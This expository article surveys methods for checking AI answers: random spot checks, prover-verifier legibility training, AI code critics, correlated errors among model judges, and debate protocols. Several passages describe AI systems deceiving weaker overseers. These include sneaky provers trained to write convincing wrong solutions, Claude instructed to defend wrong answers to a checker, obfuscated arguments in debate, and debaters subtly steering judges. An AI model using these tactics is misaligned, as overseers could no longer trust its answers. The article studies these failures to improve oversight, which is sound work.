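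Passing five Freivalds checks, each with a 1% chance of a slip, multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at least 0.951/0.0328, or about 29. Approval from the strong reviewer described at the start, who caught 90% of errors, multiplied them by only 9.5. If the AI also gives an inadequate answer in 1% of checks, the five checks could reject up to 9.6% of right answers.

Breaking a review into small checks can also reduce the reviewer's slips. Zhang and colleagues compared five Freivalds checks on 20-by-20 matrices with doing the whole multiplication directly. The direct method is exact, but they assumed a person would carry it out correctly only 93.8% of the time. It could therefore accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the five checks. That advantage depends heavily on the assumption. When they halved the mental effort assigned to the direct method, its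 rate fell to 3.4%.

### Which everyday questions have such checks

A small check is useful only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure, or to explain itself again, doesn't meet this standard because the chatbot may defend a wrong answer as easily as a right one. In Zhang's protocol, these exchanges use up a round and add no evidence. In Bean's study, one patient held back a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestion. That patient did better, but nobody knows how often a wrong diagnosis would have passed the test.

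Random checks suit some everyday tasks, such as comparing lines in an expense report with receipts or looking up references from a list. If a quarter of the citations in a long brief were invented, a reader who looked up 11 at random would have less than a 5% chance of missing every invented one. To be as sure of catching a single invented citation, the reader would have to look up nearly all of them.

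Many other questions have no such list. The office worker who asked whether a contract clause was enforceable could confirm every case the assistant cited and still miss the one it left out. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, personal preferences and contested judgments, which have no agreed right answer to check against. They also warn that the records may be wrong. A schedule can match every entry in Lee's calendar and still be wrong if Lee forgot to update the calendar.

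If a check is precise enough to have a known success rate, software can often run it on the whole answer. A program could instantly check all 20 schedule requirements, and software can check some mathematical proofs in full. Random checks by people are therefore most valuable where each check requires human judgment.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) studied this case mathematically in *How to Avoid Debate*. In their model, a program verifies the answer using a few human judgments, which it treats as correct. One of their examples is a long legal contract in which a person would have to judge every passage. They showed that a few spot checks are enough if a small share of wrong judgments can't change the overall result. If a contract is unacceptable only when at least 10% of its passages contain errors, checking 29 random passages of an unacceptable contract gives a 95% chance of finding an error,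 whether the contract has 1,000 passages or 10,000.

Real contracts often don't meet this condition, because one bad clause can ruin them. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every task. When the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This makes the result less sensitive to any one mistake, but it requires more judgments and works poorly if people tend to make the same mistakes.

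Their method needs only one AI system, which they see as an advantage over having two argue opposite sides. But the result is theoretical, and they did not test the method on people or real contracts.

### Simulations with AI models as users

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations without human participants. One AI model answered a question and broke its argument into smaller claims, and a second model accepted the argument, rejected it or challenged its weakest point. Most of the data came from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which supplied 513 multiple-choice questions in many academic fields.

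The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer when that answer was right and when it was wrong. The last column shows how much acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right.

| Answering model / checking model | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12.2 |
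| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57.4% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini was a good checker on GPQA, although it rejected almost half of the right answers. The Gemini result on GPQA is uncertain because the answering model gave only eight wrong answers. On HLE, Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was right, because it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

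Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. A checker with little knowledge can still notice that one step doesn't follow from another. This may be why GPT-5.4-mini did so well in chemistry, where it accepted only 16% of the answers but all of those were right. Such a checker has a much harder time noticing a false fact stated with confidence. A layperson questioning a chatbot about medicine or law is in a similar position.

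Zhang and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198, or 6.1%. When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and that it should keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. Those rates are fairly low, but the test covered only two ways of deceiving the checker, and a better one might succeed more often.

None of these results tests the two theorems, which require checks with a known success rate and a fixed threshold. Haiku chose its own questions and decided for itself when to stop. The simulations also don't measure how often people would make mistakes or get tired. Zhang and colleagues cite one discouraging experiment with people, by Saunders and others in 2020, in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some of the bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps,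 and their combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues propose a new study that would give people the same total time to check a claim all at once, in small pieces, or in small pieces that they request from an AI.

### Training models to write answers people can check

A user's checks also depend on how clearly the AI writes, which OpenAI had already tried to improve through training. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that when a model was trained only to get school maths problems right, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were usually correct.

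Their remedy was a game between two models. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger prover played one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers then trained a new verifier on the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones, and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool with each round, and the helpful solutions became clearer.

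Kirchner and colleagues tested the effect on 75 human checkers, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, the checkers judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the new model solved many more problems. Their accuracy fell when they checked solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

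The clearer solutions were less often correct, a drawback Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The training also needed problems with known answers, so it would be hard to apply where nobody knows the right answer. It also produced a model that was good at writing wrong solutions. In a pilot with ten people, these sneaky solutions became harder to spot over time, though the pilot had design flaws.

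Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. On the test problems, 57.0% of the solver's answers were right before translation and 56.9% after, while a single model trained in a similar way to OpenAI's got 22.3% right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it also kept nearly all of the wrong answers, which someone still has to catch. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

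## AI critics that point out errors to people

A clearly written solution is easier to check, but someone still has to find any mistakes in it. A critic is an AI model that helps with this search by reading the task and the answer, picking out a passage and explaining what may be wrong with it. The judge, the person or weaker model that decides whether the answer is right, then has the narrower task of checking whether the critic is right about that passage.

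### Confirming a fault that the critic has named

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example from programming. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a folder called /safedir. A simplified version of a faulty answer looks like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
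    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path)
```

The function works out the file's full path and refuses to open the file unless that path starts with "/safedir". It passes the obvious tests, opening /safedir/notes.txt and refusing /home/notes.txt. CriticGPT, an OpenAI critic model, flagged that someone could get around the check with a similarly named folder. A reader who would never have thought of this can confirm it in seconds by trying one path. The path /safedir_private/salaries.txt also starts with "/safedir", so the function opens a file it should refuse.

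The critic also mentioned symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that lead to a file in another, and suggested a safer way to compare folders. That repair would block /safedir_private, but it would not stop a symbolic link unless the function first checked where the link led. A user who confirmed the first fault and pasted in the repair could therefore still have an insecure function.

A critic gives much weaker evidence when it finds nothing than when it identifies a real bug. Suppose a critic flags 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. By the formula for reviewers given at the start, finding no error multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.95/0.60, or only about 1.6.

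### From summaries to software

OpenAI first tried critics on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. For example, one critique pointed out that a story summarised as set in a medieval kingdom was set in a video game. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they also wrote better critiques. The models seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, which is another reason not to treat a lack of criticism as strong evidence that an answer is correct.

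CriticGPT is a model that points out errors in code to people. To train it, McAleese and colleagues needed bugs whose locations they knew, so they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained one model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward when they trained CriticGPT.

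CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. The AI's advantage is less clear for naturally occurring bugs. According to the paper's abstract, people preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's announcement gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.

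CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or add to them, they covered about as many problems as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so the team depended on the critic to find bugs and on the reviewers to remove its mistakes.

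McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had already rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without a critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had picked out. But a critic is useful partly because it shows people which answers to check.

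### AI code review in daily use

Software companies now use critics routinely. Programmers propose changes to a shared program by submitting pull requests, which others review before the changes go in. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI model reviews every pull request at OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only short pieces of code, the newer reviewer can read the whole program and run it. With that access, it caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

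OpenAI deliberately lets the reviewer miss some bugs so that its comments are more often right, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues describe the value of a comment as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If checking an AI critic's comment takes 5 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and catching a serious bug saves two hours, a comment is worth making when it has more than about a 12% chance of being right. If catching a minor bug saves only 10 minutes, the comment needs a 75% chance. How readily the critic should comment therefore depends on how much harm a missed error would do, so a hospital would accept more false alarms than someone writing a personal script.

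Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The other 47.3% are not all mistakes, since a programmer may agree with a comment but decide it isn't worth acting on.

Anthropic sells a similar tool, in which several AI agents look for bugs and then try to confirm them before reporting them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the tool finds problems in 84% of the company's own pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. It finds problems in 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate is probably higher, because a busy engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the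 company adopted the tool.

These figures describe the reviewers' comments and don't count the bugs the reviewers missed. Trębacz and colleagues did test their reviewer on known serious bugs, and it caught a large share of them. However, an earlier AI reviewer had found every bug in that test, and people had confirmed them, so the test could not include bugs that the earlier reviewer had missed.

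At both companies, a person still makes the final check. Anthropic says in its documentation that the tool's findings neither approve nor block a change, but Trębacz and colleagues see a serious risk that teams will start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Help that did not beat asking the model

Programmers can settle an argument with a critic by running the code. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had to judge an AI's answers in fields they did not know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For comparison, the study used consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer before a judge. In the "open" version used here, the AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is right, much as a chatbot does when a user asks it a question.

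In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. They made a guess, discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 model and then gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's first answer was right on three of the four. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation.

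| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Participants before consulting the model | 55% |
| After consulting it | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and consulting it | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The difference between 69% and 73% could be chance. Reading both arguments did make people more cautious. On average, they raised the odds they gave the model's answer by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for those who had only the conversation. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

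In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without AI. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, and the list included looking up both versions of it.

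The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. A separate group of ten people who never saw the AI's answer also scored 73%, although their individual scores ranged widely. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%.

The quality of the list was part of the problem, as experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help someone without training. Recchia and colleagues also suspected that following the list distracted people from their own line of research. Among the first participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. That gap disappeared in a later group, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

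The larger problem was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence for what one already thinks. After 20 minutes of research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may start to trust the conclusion too. The list made this easy because it suggested things to look up without identifying any of them as false. CriticGPT's comment about the folder name, by contrast, identified a fault that the reader could test directly.

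These small tests used models from 2023 and simple kinds of help, but they cast doubt on an earlier, more hopeful result by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people had probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

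### Two conditions for a useful critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured when a critic improves a judge's decisions, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. In the other, a second copy of the strong model read the solution, said whether it agreed and argued its case.

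The researchers scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had tested the claims for themselves.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge tested claims, without critic | Judge tested claims, with critic |
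|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The range for one pairing reflects two versions of the judge's instructions. Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

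Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions for this benefit. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is after reading the solution alone. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them. That was true of the strong model in all five pairings, but two still failed because the critic was no better at checking than the judge.

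The other condition is that the judge treats the criticism as a claim to test. If a critic says a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through the program with that input. The successful judges did this kind of checking almost every time. The judge in the gpt-oss pairing tested claims much less often once a critic was present, and instead summarised what each side had said.

It is hard to tell how much each condition matters from only five pairings, because both were met in the three successes and neither was met in the other two. A useful next test would pair a good critic with a careless judge, or a poor critic with a careful one.

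A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. When the researchers removed the later rounds, in which the two models replied to each other, the judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. One independent critique may therefore be enough for labelling a single answer, and it uses fewer resources than a longer debate between two opposed models.

All of the judges were AI models, so the results don't show how people would respond. The second condition is a particular worry. Laypeople in the skin-disease study followed the AI's explanations even when the explanations were wrong, and Recchia's freelancers became more confident in wrong answers after trying to check them. The programmers who worked with CriticGPT did better, but they knew the subject and had almost an hour for each answer. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions before relying on a critic. An organisation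 could do this by giving its critic and its staff answers with known errors, to see whether the critic finds more of the errors than the staff do and whether the staff reject its false alarms.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

A careful judge can reject an AI critic's false criticisms, but when the critic misses an error, there is no criticism to check. A second critic might catch the error, but this happens less often the more the two critics tend to miss the same errors.

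Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% get past both. Between these extremes, the share depends on the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. If each checker misses a share *m* of the errors, then

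$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho \, m(1 - m)$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations by asking models which of two responses was better and comparing their choices with a trusted answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The table applies that figure to the two checkers and the 500 wrong answers from the example at the start.

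| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both | Out of 500 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 5 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 30 |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0% | 50 |

A correlation of 0.56 removes more than half the benefit that an independent second checker would bring. The three models together supplied about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent ones, by the formula that Hossain and colleagues used. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would cause accurate models to be marked wrong on the same questions.

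Choosing the second model from another company did not reduce shared errors. Across the six leading models the researchers tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. Adding five of them to the six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that the GPT, Claude and Grok models reached by themselves.

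Similar patterns appear in older models and on other tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A model grading another marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one, so it tended to overrate models weaker than itself.

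*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who didn't already know the answer could not have told which model to believe.

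AI models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Using a different kind of AI may not avoid shared errors either. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that a specialised scoring model made.

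### Whether a critic from another developer helps

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Programmers act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by AI and 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. The reviewer also found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. Blind spots shared by the writer and the reviewer could explain both differences, although the two kinds of code may differ in other ways. Still, a model can catch some of its own errors, as the critics in Elasky's three successful pairings did.

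*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared Claude with models from OpenAI and Google as reviewers of Claude's own work. They reviewed 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, which contained 150 planted errors. Claude did its review in a new session, without the earlier conversation.

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 42.7% |
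| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |

The mixed pair clearly did better, but that may be because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. On the 29 items where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

The two developers' models also tended to miss the same errors. Of the 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their successes had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the errors, but both missed 65. The exact figures are uncertain because the study is small, all of the material was in Korean, and a program decided whether each comment matched a planted error.

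Outside critics also make mistakes. In Song's classification, about 9% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in the models' knowledge, and these were usually claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. A user who doesn't know the tool could delete something correct on the critic's advice, though looking up the tool would show whether it exists.

A critic can sometimes get evidence that doesn't depend on any model's training. OpenAI's reviewer can run the program it is reviewing, and a critic of a research report could open the cited pages. If a critic runs the file function on /safedir_private/salaries.txt, the file opens no matter which company built the critic. The critic still has to choose to test that path, and models with the same blind spots may all miss it.

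## Two AI systems debating before a judge who knows less

A critic's objection can be wrong, and a user who can't run the code may be unable to tell. One solution is to let the first model defend its answer, let the critic reply, and continue until their disagreement narrows to a point the user can settle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

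In the debate proposal, two equally capable systems, Alice and Bob, answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's case.

Suppose a traveller asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, she loses. She also loses if she switches to Hawaii, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska. The traveller never hears about the beaches in Bali or the summers in Alaska, because the debate follows only the line of argument that both systems think will decide the result. Irving and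 colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur who can't evaluate a professional's move can still watch two professionals play the game out and count the score.

### Following one false count down to a single number

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a large range. As a small example, Alice might claim that there are 19 primes between 1 and 64, when there are 18. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and the disputed range keeps shrinking.

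| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 57 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19, so Bob wins. The judge only had to add six pairs of small numbers and test one number. A range of about a trillion numbers would take 40 halvings. If Alice had said 18 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

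The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, to show how debate could expand the range of problems a judge can handle. A judge who checks one answer with its supporting evidence can handle problems whose solutions are quick to verify, such as finding the factors of a number. With debate, the same judge can handle every problem in a much larger class called PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer, even if it took longer than the age of the universe, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

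In symbols, Alice's answer to a question *q* is right when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here *H* is the judge, and the *x*'s are the statements in order. Alice can choose an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies, whatever they are, so that the judge finally accepts her case.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is a fast program that makes no mistakes. Real AI systems and people don't meet these assumptions, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They worried in particular that people would reject a true argument because it contradicted something they already believed.

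Their own experiment avoided that problem by using a program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't falsify them, a protection most debates lack.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can settle, the number of points the judge needs to examine grows only logarithmically with the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of points. The result again assumes that somebody can steer the judge to the right points.

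### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's count was false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people debating physics problems often couldn't locate the error. A dishonest debater could build a false case from many plausible steps without knowing which one was wrong. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the wrong step either. Barnes and Christiano call such a case an obfuscated argument.

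Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors are extremely hard to find. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of those statements is false, but anyone who could tell which one could use that ability to find the factors. If the honest debater guesses which range contains a factor, the dishonest one can split that range again.

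Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust this trick, but they found a more general method. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports their answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

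An honest case can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both, one debater says that a long argument is sound, and the other says that it must contain a mistake somewhere. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and nobody knows which, the debate does no better than the random checks described earlier.

Honest debaters can't always keep their arguments short. In one of the physics problems, the honest argument had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. Long experience with similar problems may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of an answer, but the expert may still be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

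### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or right.
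4. They repeat the process on that claim, until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

During the debate, the judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier ones. Alice gains points when Bob is wrong in the direction she predicted and loses them when he isn't. If her argument contains a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can still doubt the steps, and she can't reliably say which of his doubts is unjustified. In the factoring example, he could give each range a middling probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare him to a programmer reviewing badly organised code, who may not find the bug but can say there probably is one and ask for tests.

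However, Bob can also cast doubt on true arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with ten independent steps, all of which must hold. If Bob gives each step a 95% chance, the whole argument appears only about 60% likely to be right. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims don't overturn the conclusion. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, since a false argument still loses on average whether or not it is stable.

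It is unclear how many real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for each basic claim. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it solved her original examples. She pointed out that the condition seems to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving added that the two debaters must know roughly the same things, so the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob. Three researchers later found an error in the original theorem and became coauthors of the corrected paper, dated July 2026.

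*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of stability. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't really support it. Each time Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim, so 11 checks would almost certainly be enough to find one. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, it could be false because just one of them doesn't, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

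In Li's protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is that fragile. Otherwise, he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with odds set by a formula, and the debate continues on that claim. This works for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average. But a deep debate still has to be repeated many times. If every claim splits into 99 others in this way and the debate goes three levels down, Bob would reach a false claim in at least one debate in 64. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching Alice, compared with 970,299 claims at the bottom of the full tree. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better without assuming more about how people judge.

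### True evidence that steers the judge

A debate can reach the right verdict and still give the judge a misleading impression. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a damaged bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who argues this deserves to win. But that debater can choose true evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, although nobody asked what caused the damage. A council that reads the debate might then blame its maintenance contractor because of a suggestion that no one had reason to challenge.

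In their mathematical model, a debater shifts each of its probability estimates slightly, in a direction that reveals something about the side issue. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, so the debater still wins about as often as before, but the information revealed accumulates over many rounds.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average shift over a run of recent rounds. Over 100 rounds, this can catch a steady bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one that a challenge to a single estimate would catch. The remedy gives the judge more work and doesn't address a debater who gives one very suggestive example. The model also measures only how much the debate reveals about the side issue, so it would take an experiment with people to find out whether this would mislead a reader.

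### Early experiments and the hidden text

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers often tested debate on questions about a long text. In the more successful experiments, only the debaters could read the text, and the judge could not, to imitate the gap in knowledge between an AI system and its user. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Very short debates did not help judges in 2022. In 2023, Michael and others found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. In 2024, Khan and others found that debates between strong AI models helped both people and weaker models, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

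The results were weaker when the judge could see everything the debaters could. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate was then not significantly better than asking the weaker model for its own answer. An experiment in which non-programmers judged debates about code had mostly negative results.

Hidden texts probably helped because debaters could tell the judge something new, for example by quoting a sentence that refuted their opponent. When the judge can already see everything, they have to follow reasoning that is better than their own, and quotations don't help much with that. Users face both situations. Someone asking about a 200-page report they haven't read is like the judge without the text, while someone asking whether a contract clause in front of them is enforceable is more like the people judging code.

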